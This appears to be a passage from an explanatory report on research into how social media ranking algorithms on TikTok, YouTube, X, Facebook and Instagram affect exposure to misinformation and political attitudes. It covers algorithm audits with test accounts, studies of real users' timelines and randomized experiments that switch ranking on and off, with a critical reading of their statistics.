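The method of detection could affect estimates more than the definition of misleading content does. Most of the studies behind Budak and colleagues' figures rated websites or channels, often without data from mobile apps. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that this can overstate or understate exposure. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which also uses website ratings, notes that such ratings cannot assess text-only posts or content that isn't news. A count of links would miss most misleading TikTok videos, for example.

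Different denominators therefore probably explain much of the disagreement. The figures also come from different countries, platforms and years, and most of the American ones predate 2022. Evidence that misleading links were rare on Twitter in 2016 is of little use for judging AI-generated health videos on TikTok in 2025.

The debate has since moved to whether misinformation causes social problems or is only a symptom of them. *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026) responds to critics who see it as a symptom by arguing that the effects run in both directions. Prevalence surveys cannot settle this question because they do not measure what people believe or do after seeing a post.

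### Why engagement per follower does not isolate ranking

SIMODS also compared how much engagement different accounts receive. The table shows average interactions per post per 1,000 followers for each group in the second round, and the misinformation premium is the ratio between these averages. The last column uses views instead of interactions, which the project could do on only three platforms.

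| Platform | Low-credibility accounts | High-credibility accounts | Premium | Premium in views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8.0 | 0.70 | 11 | 5 |
| X | 11.9 | 1.26 | 9 | 5 |
| Facebook | 4.8 | 0.62 | 8 | – |
| Instagram | 13.3 | 4.3 | 3 | – |
| TikTok | 27.0 | 12.7 | 2 | 2 |
| LinkedIn | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 (not significant) | – |

The premiums here are ratios of the published averages. Science Feedback reports slightly higher premiums for X (10), Facebook (9) and Instagram (4). TikTok has the highest prevalence of misleading posts but one of the smallest premiums, so the premium is a poor guide to how much misleading content users see.

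Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* calls the premium "a structural feature of how most platforms amplify content". But a premium could arise without engagement-based ranking. On a platform with a chronological feed, a news agency and a conspiracy theorist might each have 1,000 followers and reach 300 of them with each post. If 1% of those reached react to the news agency's post and 5% react to the conspiracy theorist's, the posts receive three and 15 interactions, a premium of five.

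One account can get more views per follower than another for reasons other than ranking. Its followers may share its posts more often, or the other account may belong to a long-established news outlet with many followers who no longer use the platform. On X, low-credibility accounts received about five times as many views per follower, and viewers reacted to their posts about twice as often. Ranking could have contributed to the extra views, but the data do not show by how much.

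Public reactions can also differ from what people read in private. Budak and colleagues cite a US study of Facebook in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links shared publicly at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

Account size explains part of the premium. When Science Feedback compared YouTube accounts of similar size, the premium ranged from about 2.4 to 6.6, below the overall figure of 11. On TikTok, there was no significant premium among accounts with up to 360,000 followers. Among larger accounts, low-credibility ones averaged 20 interactions and high-credibility ones nine.

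The premium on X rose from about four in spring to more than nine in the second round, mainly because the average for high-credibility accounts fell from 2.6 to 1.26. If that average had stayed at 2.6, the premium would have been 4.6. The set of accounts also changed between rounds, and the posts from X's most viewed accounts dated from January 2026 because the researchers could not retrieve those from October. Among accounts that the project tracked throughout, the change in engagement did not differ significantly between high- and low-credibility accounts.

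Low-credibility accounts didn't consistently gain followers faster than high-credibility accounts either. They grew faster on X (1.4% a month compared with 0.4%) but more slowly on TikTok (1.6% compared with 4.3%), and the other four platforms showed no significant difference. To measure how much ranking contributes, researchers need to compare what the same users see in a ranked feed and a baseline feed.

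## Audits of live feeds

An algorithm audit examines a ranking system from outside the company. As *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) explains, researchers repeatedly give the system controlled inputs and draw conclusions from what it returns, so they don't need to see its code. In some audits, researchers supply the inputs through automated test accounts, called sock puppets. In others, they recruit real users and compare their ranked timelines with chronological ones.

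### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues used test accounts to find out whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want to see. Two ordinary accounts are hard to compare because they have seen different videos, so the researchers cloned accounts. They recorded the messages that tell TikTok what an account has watched and skipped, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them. TikTok's system then treated the new account as if it had the same viewing history, although it had never played a video.

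To check the method, the researchers cloned a cooking account four times. They then requested the next 200 videos for every account without playing or skipping any, because either action would have changed the feed. The clones' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's, and considerably more than the feeds of three accounts with no history.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. The researchers ran it five times per topic with new accounts, or fifteen times in all. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

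1. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through its For You page. It played videos on the topic to the end and skipped everything else within two seconds. A baseline account skipped every video.
2. The researchers made four clones of the interested account. Two of them skipped every video. The other two watched videos on the topic and then pressed "Not Interested".
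3. One account in each pair carried on as before, while the other went back to watching videos on the topic.

The feed adapted quickly in the first phase. The chosen topic made up 44.5% of videos for cooking and sports betting, and 38% for fitness. In the baseline feeds, cooking made up 8.5% and each of the other topics 1.5%. A language model classified videos as on or off topic from their descriptions, hashtags and similar text. Its labels matched those of human raters for about 95% of videos, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the real cooking shares were probably higher.

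### How far the controls worked

Kaplan and colleagues measured the size of the cuts in a separate test that covered only cooking and used two cloned accounts for each behaviour. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 122 | 30.5% | – |
| Skipped | 64 | 16% | 47.5% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% | 84.4% |

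After the accounts used the button, cooking videos made up no significantly larger share of their feeds than of the feeds of accounts with no history. Skipping left about one cooking video in six.

To decide whether two shares differed by more than chance, the researchers used a standard test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos, and p is the share in both groups combined. The researchers chose the 99% level, which requires z to exceed about 2.58. Comparing skipping with "Not Interested" gives a z of 5.2.

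Pressing "Not Interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen main runs (three for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting). The comparison put the button at a disadvantage because the accounts watched the video before pressing it, and TikTok normally treats watching as a sign of interest.

Kaplan and colleagues call a topic's return in the third phase a relapse. They counted a relapse whenever the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its partner, which was still rejecting them.

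| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

These counts could miss moderate relapses because each comparison involves only two accounts. If the account that kept rejecting the topic received 10 such videos out of 200, its partner would need to receive at least 25 to count as a relapse. The test also treats videos as independent, although watching one makes similar ones more likely, so it may overstate how certain the differences are.

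A relapse is harmful only for some users. Someone who gave up cooking videos for a month and now wants them back would be glad that the feed responds, but for someone trying to stop betting, one weak evening might undo weeks of pressing the button. Test accounts are run by software that has no preferences, so the audit can measure how the feed responds to a change in behaviour, but not whether that response matches what a user wants.

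The accounts also behaved more consistently than most people would. They rejected every video that the language model recognised as on the topic, and they never developed a new interest to replace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues say their results do not contradict users who complain that "Not Interested" doesn't work, because a reduction can be statistically clear and still be smaller than users expect.

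### Real histories and extreme ones

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, observed 68 TikTok users browsing their own feeds and analysed user-donated records of 2.65 million videos. They found that recommendations did not reflect the actions people had just taken, although many users believe that liking or sharing a video immediately changes what comes next.

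This may be compatible with the results from cloned accounts. When a test account with a history of 200 videos skips another 200, it doubles TikTok's evidence about what to recommend. The same 200 skips add only 0.4% for someone who has already watched 50,000 videos. TikTok may give recent behaviour extra weight, but a person with a long history could still have to skip far more videos than a test account to change their feed.

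Other test accounts look for what a feed can be made to deliver. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built an account that learned by trial and error which actions steered TikTok towards a chosen kind of video. Software scored each video from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the topic and how negative its tone was. After each action, the account received a reward based on the next video:

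Reward = 1 − (distance from the target ÷ √2)

If the target is 1 on both scales, a video that scores 0.8 for topic and 0.6 for negativity is 0.45 from the target, so its reward is 0.68. In one experiment, TikTok served the account twice as much negative content about mental health as it served a control account.

That result describes what a determined user can obtain, which may be very different from what a typical teenager sees. "Negative" also meant sad in tone, so a video about how hard it is to recover from an eating disorder without support would count, although some viewers might find it helpful.

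### Misinformation recommendations on YouTube

Many early audits examined YouTube. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on AI and radicalization, describes one that found that recommendations frequently led viewers of milder "alt-lite" channels to more extreme "alt-right" ones. The review calls YouTube's role contested. After the company changed its recommendations around 2019, some studies found that the new ones steered traffic away from extreme content and towards mainstream media.

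A feed can still adapt to a viewer who chooses misinformation. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) noted that researchers had studied how filter bubbles of misleading videos form, but not how users might get out of them. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) reported that test accounts could get out by watching videos that debunked the misinformation. It is encouraging that the software responds this way, but the people most convinced by a false claim are probably the least likely to watch a series of videos refuting it.

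Most audits cover only behaviour on the platform. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) describes a way to test whether reading misinformation elsewhere on the web changes YouTube's recommendations. Each test account starts with a clean browser, watches a sports video so that YouTube's homepage begins to offer recommendations, and then visits 20 articles from one category of news or misinformation site. The researchers compare the homepage before and after the visits. The accounts are not signed in to Google, so the design does not cover people who browse while logged in.

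### Vaccines, climate and politics on TikTok

The newest large audit of this kind on TikTok found that the feed tended to move accounts away from topics associated with misinformation. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts through US connections in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account had an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Most had a fixed position on the topic, such as opposing vaccines, and four followed both sides of US politics.

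The accounts spent a day searching for and watching suitable videos, then 9 or 15 days on the For You page. A language model read each video's description and audio transcript. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it. Most accounts also responded to cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison.

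Pecher and colleagues tracked three changes separately: how much of the feed matched the account's interests, how much of that matching content was on the disputed topic, and which side it took. An invented account that opposes vaccines and likes cooking illustrates why they did so:

| Per 100 videos | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Videos on either interest | 40 | 50 |
| Videos about vaccines | 20 | 10 |
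| Videos against vaccines | 12 | 8 |
| Share of vaccine videos that are against | 60% | 80% |

This feed has become more personalised and more one-sided about vaccines, yet it shows fewer anti-vaccine videos. The real results were partly similar. TikTok strongly favoured cooking over vaccines and climate change, which the researchers call a neutralising effect, but the videos it recommended on disputed topics generally agreed with the account's position.

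The preference for cooking may reflect the supply of videos rather than deliberate suppression of misinformation by TikTok. Kaplan and colleagues found through their baseline accounts that cooking is a very common subject, so an account that likes both cooking and vaccine videos may soon run out of popular vaccine videos. The audit also classified videos by the side they took without checking their accuracy, and a video against climate policy can be entirely factual.

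US politics was an exception to the neutralising effect. TikTok kept recommending videos about it, and the feeds drifted towards videos critical of right-wing politics. By contrast, an earlier audit from around the 2024 US election found that TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos even if they had started with left-leaning ones. Another earlier audit found that new accounts received more right-leaning content, while existing accounts received more content from their own side. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the change. A different party was in power by then, and critics of a government often have more to post about.

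### Why older findings may not hold

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tested how well such results last by repeating earlier audits in January and February 2025. In the oldest audit, done more than three years earlier, following an account had affected recommendations most, and watching a video had mattered as much as liking it. When the researchers repeated that audit, watching had the strongest effect, which grew when an account watched for longer or replayed the video.

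TikTok may have changed its ranking, but the test accounts could also explain part of the difference. The researchers requested the data TikTok held on the accounts and found signs that the recommender had ignored some of their likes and follows. Following did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary accounts. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, but their accounts watched the videos they liked, which would have given the recommender a usable signal even if it ignored their likes and follows. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app because about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, and this avoided the problem.

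Mosnar and colleagues found that changing the measure of personalisation, or slightly changing the accounts' interests, could also reverse a conclusion. The replication took about nine months of full-time work, which helps explain why researchers rarely check one another's audits. The broad finding that TikTok quickly learns from viewing time has held up across several studies, but claims about which political side it favours have not. An audit from 2021 or 2024 is also weak evidence about the feed in late 2026.

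Audits using test accounts on Twitter and X have provided more evidence about politics than about accuracy. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) summarises several of them. One from 2021 found that the ranked feed showed more niche partisan accounts and fewer sources with followers on both sides. A later one found a small but consistent tilt towards right-leaning authors. Another ran 120 test accounts during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure among people who did not follow them. None of these results measures how many false posts the feed contained.

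### Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines

An audit of real users starts from the accounts they have chosen to follow. Milli and colleagues ran one from February 11 to 27, 2023, with 806 participants in the United States. Participants could take part once in each of four rounds, and together they took part 1,730 times. Each time, a browser extension covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets from the person's ranked timeline, and the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

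The table gives shares of the political tweets in each timeline, as reported in Milli and colleagues' first published version of the study.

| Political tweets | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressing hostility towards the opposing side | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |

Ranking amplified anger and hostility by a factor of about 1.2. It increased the share of tweets from the other side more than the share from the reader's own side, so it did not create a filter bubble. After reading tweets from the ranked timeline, readers felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and better about their own (by 0.08 SD).

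When asked whether they wanted to see similar tweets, participants rated tweets in the ranked timeline 0.06 SD higher than those in the chronological timeline. But they rated the ranked timeline's political tweets 0.18 SD lower, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. Engagement and stated wishes therefore conflicted mainly over politics, and even there the conflict was modest. Participants were judging specific tweets from their own timelines, which reduces the concern that their stated wishes were aspirational.

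The study recorded how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, so it cannot show whether the feeling lasted until the next day. Rating twenty tweets one by one also differs from scrolling, where people ignore most of what they pass. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The labels for anger and hostility depended on readers' own judgment, though the language model GPT-4 produced similar results when it rated the tweets' text.

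The chronological baseline may also have made the effect of ranking look smaller than it was, because people who have learned that anger spreads write angrier tweets, which appear in both timelines.

### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then asked what a timeline would look like if it followed users' answers instead of their clicks. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They selected the ten highest-scoring tweets from the 20 or so each person had rated, breaking ties at random.

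The new timeline contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and hostility than the ranked one. Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new timeline's drawback was that it showed fewer tweets from political opponents, so users saw relatively more content they already agreed with.

A small change to the method reduced this drawback. Suppose a user wants more tweets like seven of the 20, is indifferent to eight and rejects five. A ten-tweet timeline will include the seven and three of the eight. Any three give the same total score, so the platform can pick tweets that aren't hostile to the other side and satisfy the user's stated preferences equally well. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, hostility fell sharply, and users did not see more content from their own side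 than in the original timelines.

The researchers got these results by rearranging a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. A platform could choose from many more, including polite posts by political opponents, which may have been scarce in the pool. The researchers did not show anyone the new timelines as a working feed, so nobody knows whether people would have used them less.

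### Who gained from the ranking

Efstratiou and colleagues used Milli and colleagues' data to examine which accounts benefited from ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many saw each account. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 participants and the ranked timelines of 179. The ten accounts that reached the most participants in the chronological timelines included the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, the *Washington Post*, BBC World and Fox News. The top ten in the ranked timelines included none of these and consisted mostly of partisan commentators and entertainment accounts.

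A falling share for news organisations matters for information integrity because they usually check what they publish. It does not directly measure falsehood, however, and Efstratiou and colleagues did not check the tweets for accuracy.

Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and its verification status. That fits a ranking that rewards provocation and closeness to Musk rather than conservative views as such. But the researchers compared existing accounts, and other differences between them could have contributed.

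### Replies and conflicting values on X

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values X promotes with those its users say they hold. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. They measured users' values with a standard psychological scheme of 19 values, such as caring, tolerance and tradition, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed.

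The researchers compared the two sets of values with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. For n values without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks. This invented example uses four values:

| Value | Rank for the user | Rank by amplification | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 1 |
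| Tolerance | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tradition | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4, and the feed tends to promote what this user cares about least.

In the study, the average correlation between users' values and the posts of the accounts they followed was 0.30, so people had evidently chosen accounts that roughly suited them. The correlation between users' values and what the ranking amplified was −0.15. This correlation is weak and describes how X selected from followed accounts, so the resulting feed could still have matched users' values fairly well overall. It also excludes posts from accounts they didn't follow.

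Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in users' activity over the next 24 hours. The table shows how closely users' values matched each kind of activity, along with the amplification result.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

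People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they replied to posts that had little connection with their values or, for Democrats, slightly conflicted with them. X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers therefore propose a feedback loop in which a user argues with a post, the system counts the reply as a sign of interest and shows more similar posts, and the user replies again.

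The evidence for the loop itself is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded reactions, and the analysis included 961 reactions from 149 people, which would mean only about 65 replies. The researchers also did not track whether a reply changed a user's later feeds, and they say future work must test the mechanism causally.

At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The ranking favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others. If X ranked posts this way for everyone, for whatever reason, Democrats would see a larger mismatch even if they never replied to anything. In a repeat of the study, the correlation with amplification was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

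In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users to choose the values they wanted in their feeds and then reordered the posts accordingly. The new order had almost no relation to the engagement-based one. The average Kendall correlation was 0.06, meaning the two rankings agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs of posts, compared with 50% by chance. A feed that ignores users' values would produce this result, so the result does not show that X works against those values.

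In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the audit in a post that supports the feedback loop, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" and that angry replies had led people to see more of it. He also wrote that X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" the month before, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

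The weights X published that August show a smaller change. The weight for replies between accounts that follow each other rose from 5 to 20, an increase of 15 points but only fourfold. Checking the claimed drop in ragebait would require an audit of X's feeds from before and after July 2026, but Epstein and colleagues' data end in October 2024.

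## Experiments that switch a platform's ranking on or off

Audits compare what two feeds contain. Two large experiments instead tested how feeds affect users, by randomly assigning them either a platform's own ranking or a chronological feed. One ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, and the other on X in the summer of 2023.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics ran the first experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). They had accepted invitations shown at the top of their feeds in August 2020. From September 24 to December 23, some saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept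 the usual ranked feed.

According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the researchers expected a chronological feed to bring the two political sides closer together on policy issues. They also expected it to reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other, and expected users of that feed to know less about the campaign.

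The chronological feed changed what people saw. The table uses averages and percentage changes from the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, and the chronological shares are calculated from them.

| Share of the feed | Ranked | Chronological | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | +15.2% |
| Facebook: untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | +68.8% |
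| Facebook: uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | −43% |
| Instagram: political content | 5.3% | 5.6% | +4.8% |
| Instagram: untrustworthy sources | 1.3% | 1.6% | +22.1% |
| Instagram: uncivil content | 1.6% | No decrease | – |

In late 2020, Facebook's ranking therefore raised the share of uncivil content by about 75% and cut the share from untrustworthy sources by about 41%, compared with a chronological feed. This is evidence against the claim that engagement-based ranking spreads unreliable content and that a chronological feed would fix it. Iyer reports that neither change was statistically significant on Instagram.

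People with a chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms. The control group spent 73% more time per day than the average US user and the chronological group spent 37% more, so the chronological group spent about 21% less time than the control group. If both groups scrolled at the same pace, someone with a chronological feed would have seen 79 posts for every 100 in a ranked feed. About 3.5 of those 79 would have come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 2.6 of the 100, so spending less time would not have offset the larger share of untrustworthy posts.

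One likely reason for the increase is that newest-first ordering favours accounts that post constantly. Another is that Facebook's ranking demoted some posts as well as predicting engagement. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a rule that reduced the circulation of posts by users who had repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers rated false. The experiment used a similar criterion, classing sources as untrustworthy if they had at least two such ratings. Switching to a chronological feed removed both the engagement predictions and the demotions, so the experiment cannot show how a ranking based on engagement alone would have treated these sources.

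Despite the changes in content, the chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, either kind of polarization, or political participation. According to Iyer, the researchers' possible explanations include that three months may be too short and that participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Participants with the chronological feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

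### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group's ranking had changed during the experiment. Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, which the *Science* paper had not reported. Jackson, who worked on the congressional investigation of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, describes 12 of them. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely software rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 40% likely would lose 40% of its distribution. Another demoted posts containing keywords associated with claims of voter fraud. Meta ended this measure on November 30 and brought it back after January 6.

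Bagchi and colleagues analysed separate Meta data on views of news links from more than a thousand outlets. After the election, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. They concluded that the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds. They acknowledged that they defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues, and that the drop did not coincide exactly with the experiment.

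As a rough estimate, if the measures cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% for the whole experiment, Facebook's normal ranking would have shown about 3.4% without them, instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then be 28% higher than the ranked feed's share, instead of 69% higher. If the measures began on election day, November 3, they covered at most 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the chronological feed's share would be about 46% higher. This assumes that the measures had no effect on the chronological feed, although they probably changed what other people shared. Still, correcting for the measures seems more likely to shrink the result than to reverse it.

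According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had warned the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair defence, but readers could not have known from the paper that the ranking had changed partway through the experiment. Because the experiment took place during an election emergency, its result is weak evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

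The dispute is also about who controls such research. Meta could reject the academics' designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the project's independent evaluator, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### X in 2023

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that needed no cooperation from the platform. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked For You feed and a chronological Following feed, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the experiment, which lasted seven weeks on average. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

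Gauthier and colleagues also recorded which feed each person had been using beforehand. Random assignment then produced four groups:

| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to chronological | Assigned to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 stayed | 580 switched the ranking on |
| Ranked | 1,841 switched the ranking off | 1,918 stayed |

The difference between the two groups in the first row is the effect of switching the ranking on, and the difference between the two groups in the second row is the effect of switching it off. The Meta experiment could measure only the effect of switching it off, because all its participants started with ranked feeds.

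The next table gives the effects of assignment in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feed had no effect.

| Outcome | Switching on (95% interval) | P | Switching off | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | 0.014 | −0.06 | 0.081 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.150 |
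| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.026 | 0.00 | 0.992 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.773 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.453 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.824 | 0.00 | 0.883 |

In the raw answers, 25.2% of those who switched the ranking on called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Communication researcher Judith Möller calls the effects small in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?* and says media typically have more influence on which issues people find important.

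The lack of an effect on affective polarization matches the Meta result. But rankings built by researchers did change polarization in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), so feeds can affect this outcome.

### News outlets, activists and new follows

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological and ranked feeds. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds but 11.3% in the ranked ones. The ranking demoted both liberal and conservative outlets. The share of posts by political activists was higher in the ranked feeds (27.3%, up from 21.5%), as was the share by entertainment accounts (51.6%, up from 42.4%).

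The ranking tilted feeds towards conservative content, raising conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were still more common, partly because 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

That tilt may be a by-product of ranking by engagement. Posts in the ranked feeds averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X promoted highly engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time. The experiment tested the whole ranking system, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from a deliberate preference for one side.

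The ranking also affected whom people followed. Among participants who shared their account names, those who switched the ranking on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD (95% interval 0.05 to 0.32). Switching it off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

When people follow new accounts while using the ranked feed, posts from those accounts also appear in their chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues measured this effect by examining participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the ranked feed than for those kept on the chronological one. Switching back at that point would not have restored their old feed.

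### How strong the evidence is

The evidence on switching the ranking on comes from only 1,206 participants, about a quarter of the sample. The researchers did not calculate a sample size beforehand, because their budget determined how many people they could pay. Several P-values are around 0.02, which is modest evidence when a study tests many outcomes. A strict correction for the seven composite outcomes in the survey analysis would require a P-value below about 0.007. The combined attitude measure meets this threshold, with a P-value of 0.004, and the Ukraine result is at the threshold. The results for engagement, policy priorities and views on the Trump investigations do not meet it.

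The combined measure is therefore the best evidence of an effect, but its estimate of 0.12 SD may be too high. Given the width of the confidence interval, an estimate had to be at least 0.085 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, an experiment of this size would detect it less than a third of the time, and every statistically significant estimate would be at least 40% too large.

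Other checks are reassuring. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, and the results changed little when they adjusted for participants' characteristics. About 22% of participants dropped out, but at almost the same rate for both assigned feeds. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although Gauthier and colleagues say the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

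### Why switching on and off gave different results

A significant effect in one group and no significant effect in another do not prove that the effects differ, especially when the groups differ in size. Here, the null result came from the larger group. If switching the ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. It rose by 0.02 SD, and its P-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. In a rough test based on the published figures, the effects departed from symmetry by 0.14 SD (standard error 0.05), which is unlikely to be chance. The same test showed no clear asymmetry for engagement.

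"We did not expect the effects to be so clearly one-directional," co-author Philine Widmer said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). The researchers think people who had been using the ranked feed had already followed the accounts it promoted, and so kept seeing them after the ranking was switched off.

The average answers fit this explanation:

| Answer | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
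|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who switched the ranking on resembled those who had used it all along, while people who switched it off had hardly changed.

However, participants had chosen their original feeds, so the comparison between the two halves of the table is not randomised. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it could not account for unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. The experiment also did not follow the same people as they switched the ranking on and then off again. Doing so would test more directly whether the change in opinions lasts.

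### What a switch-off study can miss

Suppose that over five years a ranked feed leads someone to follow 20 political activists. Switching to a chronological feed removes recommended posts from strangers but keeps those 20 accounts, and if they post often, the user may see more of their posts than before. An experiment that compares this user with someone who keeps the ranked feed measures the effect of removing the ranking now, not how the user's opinions would have developed without those five years of ranking.

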